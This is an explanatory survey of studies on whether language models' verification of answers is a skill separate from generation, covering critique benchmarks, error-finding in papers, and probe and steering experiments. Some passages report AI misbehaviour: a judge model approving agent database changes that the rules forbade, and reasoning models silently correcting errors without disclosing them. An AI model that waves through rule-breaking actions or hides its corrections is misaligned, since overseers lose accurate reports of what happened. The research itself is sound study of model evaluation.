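Their main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. They added artificial tasks for which a program could check both the answers and the critiques. The table shows, for four of the tasks, whether verdicts or critiques worked better for picking the right answer.

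| | What a critique must identify | Better at picking the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A real flaw, in a person's judgment | Verdicts |
| Satisfying a logical formula | A clause that does not hold | Verdicts |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critiques |
| Reading comprehension | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer | Critiques |

Both verdicts and critiques led to better answers than a single attempt, unless the model couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, verdicts outperformed critiques by about the same margin at every model size. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express in their critiques.

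The critique score includes some outside help, because a person or program rejects the model's wrong guesses about faults. This may explain why critiques did better than verdicts on addition and reading comprehension. It also makes the result for summaries more striking, since verdicts did better there without that help.

However, a model can correctly judge that a summary is flawed without knowing what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognize the style of a person who wrote some of the training summaries and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. Its verdicts would then be better than chance, but it would have no hidden knowledge to put into a critique. The human standard was also imperfect, since people found faults in 54% of the model's summaries when working alone and in 78% when they could read the model's critiques.

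Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though the flaws in them were fewer and harder to find. This fits the idea that better solvers are better critics. The pattern was less clear on the artificial tasks, and the researchers saw no strong reason to expect it everywhere.

### Model size and uncertain answers

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models critique about 3,000 answers by Google's PaLM 2 models to questions from GSM8K, HumanEval and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Each critic analyzed an answer step by step, then judged whether it was correct. Only large models did clearly better than guessing, and even the best struggled to judge their own answers.

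Luo and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They chose questions on which models were uncertain between a right and a wrong answer and, where possible, used the most common wrong answer to each. A small model that scores near chance on this test might still catch more obvious mistakes.

They also found that models judged less accurately on questions they were unsure how to answer. To measure certainty, they sampled many answers to a question and calculated

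$$\text{certainty} = -\log\frac{n_2}{n_1}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of times the most common answer appeared and $n_2$ is the number for the runner-up. If 40 answers agree and the runner-up has 10, certainty is 1.39. If the counts are 30 and 27, it is about 0.11.

One example, also with a certainty of 0.11, concerns razors sold in packs of four for $4. Heather buys two packs, the second pack is free, and she has a $2 coupon. The largest PaLM 2 model counted the price of both packs and got 75 cents per razor. When it critiqued this answer, it accounted for the free pack, divided $2 by eight and got the correct price of 25 cents. It had evidently solved the problem again. A model that reaches the right answer about as often as a particular wrong one will sometimes get it right while checking, so this success is weak evidence of a separate skill.

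Luo and colleagues also had models confirm their answers by self-critique before presenting them. On mathematics word problems, this removed an average of 9.55% of the errors that remained after voting, so an error rate of 20% would fall to about 18%.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people at producing text and images and at understanding them. In the tests of understanding, models had to choose the right answer from several options or answer questions about content they had generated. Models could outdo people at producing content but fell short of them on the tests of understanding. This result is compatible with what Saunders and colleagues found, although it seems to contradict the idea that checking is easier than producing. A model can write better than a person and judge worse than a person, while still being better at judging than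 at writing when both are measured on the same scale.

Song and colleagues (2024) measured the generation-verification gap, the improvement a model gets from judging its own answers, in several model families. With some ways of asking for a verdict, but not all, the relative gap (the improvement as a share of the largest possible one) grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. In those cases, larger models gave better answers and also benefited more from judging them, but this doesn't settle whether one ability produces both effects.

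### Judging questions the model can't answer

*Variation in Verification* reports that models that solve more problems are generally better verifiers, although the relationship depends on how difficult the problems are. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when models checked answers from other model families, but not when they checked their own. Stronger models do better at most tasks, so these correlations are weak evidence that solving and critiquing are a single skill.

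Comparing questions within a single model avoids this problem, because the model's size and training stay the same. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) does this with more than 1,200 model answers that people had labeled right or wrong. Models that seemed to agree well with the human labels across all questions struggled on the ones they could not answer themselves. The average can hide this weakness, because a model may do well on the many questions it can answer.

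Some questions may be hard both to answer and to judge, so this pattern alone doesn't show that missing the answer caused the bad verdicts. A more informative experiment in *No Free Labels* gave the judges a correct answer written by a person, and their verdicts improved. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model and a weaker solver than GPT-4o, agreed with people better when using high-quality reference answers than GPT-4o did when using reference answers written by models.

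This is the strongest evidence here that critique and generation are a single skill. It implies that the judges had trouble mainly because they didn't know the answer, not because they lacked a general ability to evaluate. It shows that knowing the answer is enough for a good verdict, but not that it is always necessary. A judge can reject a proposed solution to a logical formula by finding one clause that fails, without knowing any solution. This may be why revision helped so much in the satisfiability tests by Stav and colleagues.

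A check that takes little work helps only if the model carries it out. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a language model judge 2,160 simulated customer service cases in which an agent could change an airline's or a shop's database. Im compared its verdicts with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database against the correct one. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of cases.

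In 11 cases, the agent made a change that the rules did not allow. The judge approved at least 10 of these changes, even when it could read the rules, and a stronger judge approved six. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did. The stronger judge did better, but both judges often failed to make this comparison, which requires no skill at customer service.

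Verdicts also depend on how strict a judge is, which may have little to do with how well it solves problems. In the proof tests by Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the valid proofs but also most of the invalid ones. If it had been stricter, it would probably have rejected more of both without knowing any more mathematics. Two equally good solvers can therefore score very differently as critics.

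### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generation-verification gap. A computational gap exists when checking a solution takes less work than finding it. An aesthetic gap exists when a model prefers better writing than it can produce. They studied the third kind, factual gaps, in which a model recognizes a fact that it can't recall.

To control what the models had seen, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. They wrote ten training sentences for each fact and fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on them. They then tested whether the models could supply the answer, accept it when it appeared in a question, and reject a plausible wrong answer.

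To avoid rewarding a model that says yes to everything, Davidson and colleagues subtract the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. If $t$ and $w$ are again the true and false acceptance rates and $\alpha$ is the share of proposed answers that are wrong, the verification score is

$$(1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha\,(1-w) - \max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$$

When a tenth of the proposed answers are wrong, a judge that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time but scores zero on error detection. When half are wrong, a useful judge only has to beat 50% accuracy.

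All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. At one stage, verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. The gap closed with further training in most models, but it persisted in the smallest Phi-4 model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old answers collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and leveled off.

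Davidson and colleagues also replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training the models. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training data did not include a statement that the old answer was wrong, and real news often omits this too.

These results show that verification and generation can diverge, but a single memory could produce all three results without a separate skill for each task. Suppose each possible answer has some strength in the model's memory, and the model produces the strongest answer but accepts any answer whose strength passes a threshold. Early in training, the right answer could pass the threshold before it becomes strong enough for the model to produce it. Training on other facts could weaken it so that the model no longer produces it but still accepts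 it. After an update, the new answer would be the strongest, while the old one could still pass the threshold.

This explanation also suggests why recognition does little for self-critique. When a model answers a factual question wrongly, its answer is probably already strong in its memory, so it will tend to accept that answer. The model may find it much easier to reject a wrong answer that someone else has chosen. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found almost no generation-verification gap when models filtered their own answers to factual questions.

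The same stages appear in larger models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For facts with little coverage on the web, the models could neither produce nor verify the answers. With more coverage, they could verify answers they couldn't produce, and with the most coverage they could do both. They reached the last stage more often for recent events than for older ones, and never fully reached it for the lottery numbers. For facts, the gap between verifying and producing answers depends heavily on how often the model has seen the fact, so two models of equal ability could have very different gaps on the same question.

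### Finding errors in research papers

The strongest models have recently become very good at finding known errors in long documents. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested this on economics papers that evaluate policies such as taxes and subsidies. They developed a list of error types, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and measured recall, the share of planted errors that a model finds.

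The first reasoning models, eighteen months before the study, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five out of six, and in July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price at which a model could find half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% applies to papers with a single planted error. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one, and the models' confidence scores were not reliable enough to show which papers still needed a human reader. The test also covers only the types of error on the list, and a real paper could contain types that nobody has classified.

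High recall is also less useful if the model reports many errors that don't exist. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of reported errors that were real, with an expert's help. But they measured it for an earlier model, Codex 5.5 on its high setting, which had the best recall when they selected it, so there is no precision figure for the model with 99% recall.

How much precision matters depends on how common errors are. Suppose 2% of 1,000 citations are fabricated, and a checker flags 90% of those but also 10% of the real ones. It will correctly flag 18 citations and wrongly flag 98, so 84% of its warnings will be false. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, also uses 2% as a realistic estimate. At that rate, more than 19 out of 20 warnings from some checkers would be false.

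*HALLMARK* also shows how a model that flags more citations can appear to be a better critic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged a larger share of the citations labeled as fabricated than the Claude Opus model in the comparison. But an audit found that 27 of the papers labeled as fabricated were real. Sonnet had flagged 19 of these and Opus only 8, so part of Sonnet's higher recall came from flagging real papers.

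Precision can be high when the model is given the evidence it needs. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tests whether models can tell if the numbers in papers written by AI research agents are traceable to their sources. Claude Opus 5.5 received the same evidence as the human annotators. Of the 102 claims it accepted, 91 were traceable, a precision of 89%. It recognized 97% of all traceable claims. The task mainly requires comparing a claim with a record, and the model relied on a separate program to find the right entries.

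OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5 in code review, with special scaffolding and access to the whole code repository. A newer model can therefore be a better critic without simply flagging more code, though the scaffolding and access may explain some of the improvement.

Errors that researchers made by accident are harder to find than the CRED results might suggest. Barkallah and colleagues collected mathematics papers whose authors later corrected errors in them, then asked models to list the errors and their locations. Even after eight attempts per paper, the models missed about 40% of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that were not among the known ones. Some of these may be real errors that the authors never noticed, so the models' true precision could be higher than measured.

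The difference between 99% and 60% doesn't measure the effect of planting errors, because the subjects, models and prompts also differ. But there are good reasons to expect planted errors to be easier to find. A planted error is a change to an otherwise consistent paper, so it may conflict with other parts of the text. An accidental error may affect everything that follows it, which makes the rest of the paper agree with it. The author, who is an expert, has also read the paper at least once without catching the error.

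### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on judgments that have no planted error or answer key. They asked models to choose between AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and compared the choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs; the estimate for other researchers was 77%.

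Even experts often disagree about such proposals. At first, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences the researchers were highly confident in. It reached 77% among only those pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The models therefore did poorly on the cases that experts found clearest.

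The comparison probably favors the models. To estimate human agreement, Baig and colleagues combined scores that researchers had given to each proposal, and the two scores for a pair could come from different people. The models saw both proposals together, which Baig and colleagues consider easier than scoring them one at a time. The test is also small, with confidence intervals that extend about 10 points in each direction, so Fable 5's score is at the edge of the range that guessing could explain.

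Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions, choosing correctly on 69% of them. If these 74 are among the same 92 pairs, it chose correctly on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on such pairs, models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question. A researcher might prefer a proposal that answers it less directly but is more likely to work.

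This test gave no clear sign that better problem solvers are better judges of proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, among the best models at general agent tasks, both scored near chance. GPT-5.6-Sol appears to be the model behind Codex 5.6 Sol, which had found 99% of the planted errors on CRED a month earlier. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, and with so few pairs, the differences between them mean little.

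The low scores may reflect the difficulty of judging research proposals rather than a general weakness at critique. In the CRED tests, a model can confirm an error by comparing a claim with the data, the method or another part of the paper. For a proposal, it has to predict whether the work would succeed and whether the result would matter, which researchers often learn only by doing such work. The model is also scored against expert opinion, so if the experts share a mistaken view, it will lose points for correctly disagreeing with them.

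### Comparing a model's work with a person's

CRED and TASTE don't test whether a model can recognize that someone else has done a task better than it did. For example, they don't test whether a model that has written a research report would still prefer its own after reading a better one by a person.

The model may favor its own text, as in some of the tests by Roytburg and colleagues. But it may instead not know what makes the human report better. A model that can't tell which findings matter will leave them out of its own report and won't rate another report higher for including them. The same gap in judgment would then cause both the weak report and the wrong preference.

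Roytburg and colleagues' control could separate the two explanations by replacing the model's own report with an equally weak one from another model. If the model still chose the weak report just as often, its standards would be at fault. If it now chose the human report, that would mean it could already recognize the better report but had favored its own.

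## Whether solving and checking use different parts of the network

Researchers study how a network produces its verdicts by examining its activations, the numbers each layer passes on, and changing them to see what happens. Their results bear on three claims: that the activations contain information about whether an answer is right, that the model uses this information when it judges or revises an answer, and that the network computes the verdict separately from the answer. The first two could be true without the third if the model checks only by solving the problem again.

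### Whether the activations contain the information

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train it on labeled examples without changing the model. If the probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones on new problems, the activations contain information related to correctness.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied six reasoning models. They split each response at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash label the intermediate answers, and trained probes on the last layer's activations at the end of each part. Some of the probes were small networks, but a linear probe was often enough. The table shows the probes' AUROC (0.5 is guessing) for separating right answers from wrong ones in one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

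| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic questions | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes trained on mathematics did little better than guessing when tested on logic. But the probe trained on logic did better on mathematics than on logic, so this model's activations may contain less information about whether its logic answers are right.

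The probe could also partly predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. This prediction may reflect how hard the problem is or how well the solution is going, but it can't be a check of the answer.

Problem difficulty doesn't fully explain the scores from a probe for errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each problem five times and compared the probe's scores for wrong and right attempts. For Qwen2.5-3B, the scores averaged 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were much closer, at 0.50 and 0.45.

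The text of a response may contain much of the same information. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a classifier that saw only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. On hard mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, while the text classifier's was 0.78 and 0.77, respectively. Both differences were smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance. Yuan and colleagues found a larger difference, 0.79 against 0.59, but their text classifier saw only the words of the first reasoning step.

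Detecting that an answer is wrong is also different from locating the error. Subhnil and colleagues looked for the step after which the model could no longer recover. They had it continue from many points in each failed solution and recorded how often it still reached the right answer. No single probe located the decisive step better than a rule that used only the solution's length, because these steps tend to come late.

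### Whether the model uses it

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning once the probe gave an intermediate answer at least an 85% chance of being right. On MATH, this reduced token use by about 24%, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. They concluded that reasoning models have information about whether their answers are right but don't use it efficiently. The experiment shows that an outside program can use this information, but not whether the model does. *ChainSearch* (2026) objects that the study did not test the effect of changing the activations, and that the models may have memorized answers to MATH, which was public before they were trained.

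Yuan and colleagues tried steering, which means adding a direction to a layer's activations, or removing one, while the model writes. Removing the direction their probe associated with errors changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. The probe also did poorly at choosing among 12 answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, its choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for the most common answer. When they mixed the same model's activations in equal parts with those from a successful attempt, its accuracy fell from 65% to zero because its output became incoherent.

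They call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", meaning it reflects the quality of the reasoning but can't improve it. The blending result only weakly supports this, because an intervention that ruins all output provides little evidence about any particular signal. More importantly, these experiments measured whether the model solved more problems, not whether its verdicts changed. A model could use the signal to reject an answer and still be unable to find a better one.

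Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested whether such information shows up in what a model writes. Four models stated their confidence after each reasoning step, but none of them detected their own errors this way. When Theron inserted a confidence of 10% at the faulty step, the models corrected 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than when the figure was 95%. But the models responded to doubt whether or not it was justified, and inserting it after correct steps lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points.

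### Three attention heads that recognize a solution

The clearest evidence that particular parts of a network are used for checking comes from a model trained on a simple number puzzle. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model wrote "(not 28)" after each failed combination and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20.

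The prompt contains the target, so the model can check an attempt by comparing two numbers. Lee and colleagues looked for this comparison in the attention heads, the components that let the model draw on earlier tokens. They found that 33 of the 576 heads put at least a tenth of their attention on the target when the model reached the right result. They ranked these heads by how strongly each activated later parts of the network associated with words such as "success".

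Turning off just three attention heads almost always made the model reject correct solutions and keep searching. Lee and colleagues counted only cases where the model had written the right combination within 100 tokens, so the model could still find solutions it no longer recognized. This comes close to changing checking without changing solving, but they did not report whether the model's arithmetic or search got worse in other ways.

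The result also depends on the task. The gift-bag problem had no target, so GPT-3.5 couldn't have checked its $18 against a number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues speculate that checks based on general knowledge produce similar activation patterns, but they are less sure where in the network these would appear.

Even on CountDown, the mechanism was harder to disable in a general reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. When the researchers turned off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads, the model first marked a correct solution as wrong, but it usually then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. In Qwen2.5-3B before reinforcement learning, turning off the larger group of heads also disrupted checking, but turning off the three heads had less effect. Training therefore seems to have strengthened and concentrated a mechanism that already existed.

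### Right answers after uncorrected errors

Phan and colleagues studied a broader form of self-correction in Qwen3-4B and three reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 wrote the start of a solution, ending with an arithmetic error, and each model had to continue from there.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6, and R1-32B continued from it to a wrong total of $20. But in the final answer it wrote after its reasoning ended, the model calculated 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct total, $18. It never mentioned the mistake. Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction.

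The table shows how often this happened on GSM8K, in percent. The last column, calculated from their results without inserted errors, gives the share of the models' own wrong reasoning that was followed by a right answer.

| | Inserted error | Inserted error, new problems | Inserted error, question removed | Own wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 48.7 | 12.1 | 5 |
| R1-8B | 55.1 | 68.5 | 41.4 | 11 |
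| R1-14B | 77.4 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 7 |
| R1-32B | 74.0 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 9 |

Qwen3-4B has the lowest figure in the first column partly because it openly corrected 42.7% of the inserted errors, while the R1 models openly corrected fewer than 6%.

Memorized answers don't explain the recoveries. When GPT-5 rewrote the GSM8K problems with new names, numbers and settings, the models recovered about as often as on the originals, or more often.

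Another possibility is that the models ignore the faulty reasoning and solve the problem again. To test this, Phan and colleagues removed the question and left only the faulty reasoning. Recovery became less frequent but didn't disappear. They concluded that the models do more than ignore the reasoning, but this control doesn't rule out that the models solve the problem again. In the example, the reasoning still contains the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for baking and the price. The model can therefore calculate 3 + 4 again without seeing the question or noticing that 6 is wrong, and the final answer shows it redoing the sum.

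Redoing the sum would also explain why the models rarely recovered from their own wrong reasoning. They can usually solve a problem where an error was inserted, but their own errors tend to occur on problems they are likely to get wrong again. The figures of 5% to 11% are similar to what Tsui found when small models saw their own errors in a user's message.

### What the critique vector changes

Phan and colleagues used the recoveries to extract what they call the critique vector. As described earlier, it is the average difference between the activations in recovered runs and in ordinary correct runs. They took these activations while the model was writing its final answer. To steer a model, they replaced the activations $h$ of one layer with

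$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the critique vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. They also measured which words the vector made more likely. These included "Wait" and "however" in R1-32B, and "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B.

With $\alpha = 1$, the models' F1 scores rose by about 2 points on ProcessBench and by 1 to 7 points on BIG-Bench Mistake. With $\alpha = -1$, they fell by 2 to 5 points on ProcessBench and by 3 to 6 points on BIG-Bench Mistake. Steering with the vector for the word "wrong" had small and inconsistent effects. On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, positive steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and negative steering lowered it to just above 50%. The direction therefore affects both error detection and how often models recover from inserted errors.

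But the vector may represent something simpler than critique, namely a contradiction between the final answer and the reasoning before it. The two contradict each other in the recovered runs and agree in the ordinary runs. This explanation would also fit words such as "however". As a control, Phan and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish successful recoveries from failed ones, so that both groups contained inserted errors. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. However, successful recoveries contradict the faulty reasoning more often than failed ones do, so this control doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

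A steering direction can also change how readily a model revises without improving its judgment. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), one direction reduced the rate at which Qwen3-4B abandoned right answers under user pushback from 6.1% to zero. It also reduced the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy stayed the same. The critique vector did somewhat better, because it improved F1 scores, which also penalize false alarms, but it sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject more correct solutions.

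The critique vector also affected ordinary problem solving. Negative steering usually lowered accuracy on problems without inserted errors, by up to 10 points on AIME 2024, which is only three of its 30 problems. Positive steering gave small gains. The largest on GSM8K was Qwen3-4B's rise from 57.7% to 62.9%. But the same model had solved 96% of these problems in the experiment without inserted errors, so something in the steering setup seems to have lowered its accuracy.

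These effects on solving don't show whether checking is separate. Reasoning models check their work as they solve, so a direction used only for checking could still change the final answer. Distinguishing such a direction from one used for both solving and checking would require a comparison on problems that the model solves without checking.

### Checking before the sum is ready

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) directly compared checking and solving in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model received a word problem about adding two single-digit numbers and a finished solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples," and had to classify the reasoning as valid or invalid. Some solutions had an error in the sum, and others had one in the final sentence.

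To find the parts that affect the verdict, they used a form of activation patching, which takes three runs:

1. The model reads a faulty solution and calls it invalid, while the researchers save the activations.
2. The model reads the correct version and calls it valid.
3. It reads the correct version again, but the researchers replace the activations of one component with those saved from the faulty version.

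A component affects error detection if testing it moves the verdict toward "invalid". Testing every connection this way would take too long, so Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated each connection's effect with a faster method. Less than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce each model's preference between the two verdicts.

These parts included attention heads that compare the digits of the sum with those of the final answer, which the researchers call consistency heads. If a solution says that 5 + 8 = 13 but that Jane has 16 apples, the digits don't match and the model can detect the error. If it says that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane has 16 apples, the digits match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

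The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the models accurately judged both the faulty solution and its correct version. A model that always replied "valid" would score zero.

| | Error only in the sum | Same error in the sum and the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5 | 41.0 |

The models could add these numbers, since all four gave the correct sum every time when the text stopped after "5 + 8 =". To test whether the consistency heads caused the failures, the researchers took a solution with the repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of a few of these heads with those from a solution where only the sum was wrong. All four models then detected many more of the repeated errors.

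The order of the layers explains why the models didn't use the correct sum when checking. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that addition happened mainly in the higher layers, while the consistency heads were in the lower and middle ones. Probes could read the correct sum reliably only in the higher layers. Activations pass upward through the network, so the model had not finished calculating the sum when the heads compared the digits.

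The researchers then gave the lower layers this missing information. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they added the activations from layer 22, where the right sum was available, to layer 1 at the next digit. Detection of repeated errors improved by about 81 points, with little loss on the errors the model could already detect. This suggests that the check itself could work if it had the right sum to compare with. Detection also improved greatly in the other two small models from the Qwen and Phi families, but only modestly in Llama 3.2 3B.

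The order of the layers may be only part of the explanation. The probes could partly decode the correct sum from the middle layers of both Phi-3 Mini and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had the best and worst scores on repeated errors.

Of the studies described here, this one provides the strongest evidence that a network can compute a verdict separately from an answer. But a separate check isn't necessarily better. The models failed because the check did not use their ability to add. Comparing digits is also a very limited kind of critique, and would not have helped with the gift-bag problem, where each calculation was correct.

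The models also had to give their verdicts without writing anything first. If a model writes "5 + 8 = 13" while checking, the result computed in its higher layers becomes a token that its lower layers can read. This does roughly what the researchers did by hand. It may be one reason models asked to check an answer so often solve the problem again. It also means that a separation between solving and checking found in a small model's immediate verdict may matter much less in a reasoning model.

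### Errors the model made itself

Most of these causal experiments used planted errors or a puzzle with the target in the prompt. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) instead examines a larger model's own mistakes. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 factual questions, judged its answers and then answered again. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, and answering again raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

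The probabilities the model gave to the words of an answer while writing it predicted which wrong answers it would later reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). This suggests that the model does not judge an answer by those probabilities alone. A probe of its activations at the line break right after the answer predicted the rejections with an AUROC of 0.96, even though the model had not yet read the request to check. The activations there also weakly predicted which wrong answers the model would correct (0.61).

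Kumaran and colleagues then used patching to test whether these activations affect the verdict. Disrupting the information about the answer impaired error detection, and putting back the original activations at the line break restored it. The main findings also held for Qwen2.5 7B. These results support the claims that the information is present and that the model uses it to detect errors it made itself.

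The results are also evidence against the simplest version of the single-memory explanation for facts, in which a model accepts an answer because it was likely to generate that answer itself. But the probability of an answer depends on its wording as well as on how well the model has stored the fact, so solving and checking could still use the same memory.

Kumaran and colleagues describe the evaluation as partly independent of generation. Their claim is about the signals, not about which parts of the network produce them. At the line break after the answer, the model can take the whole answer into account, but the same layers with the same parameters process both the answer and the line break. The researchers chose factual questions without written reasoning, so the finding may not extend to mathematics, where a model can check an answer by working through the problem again.
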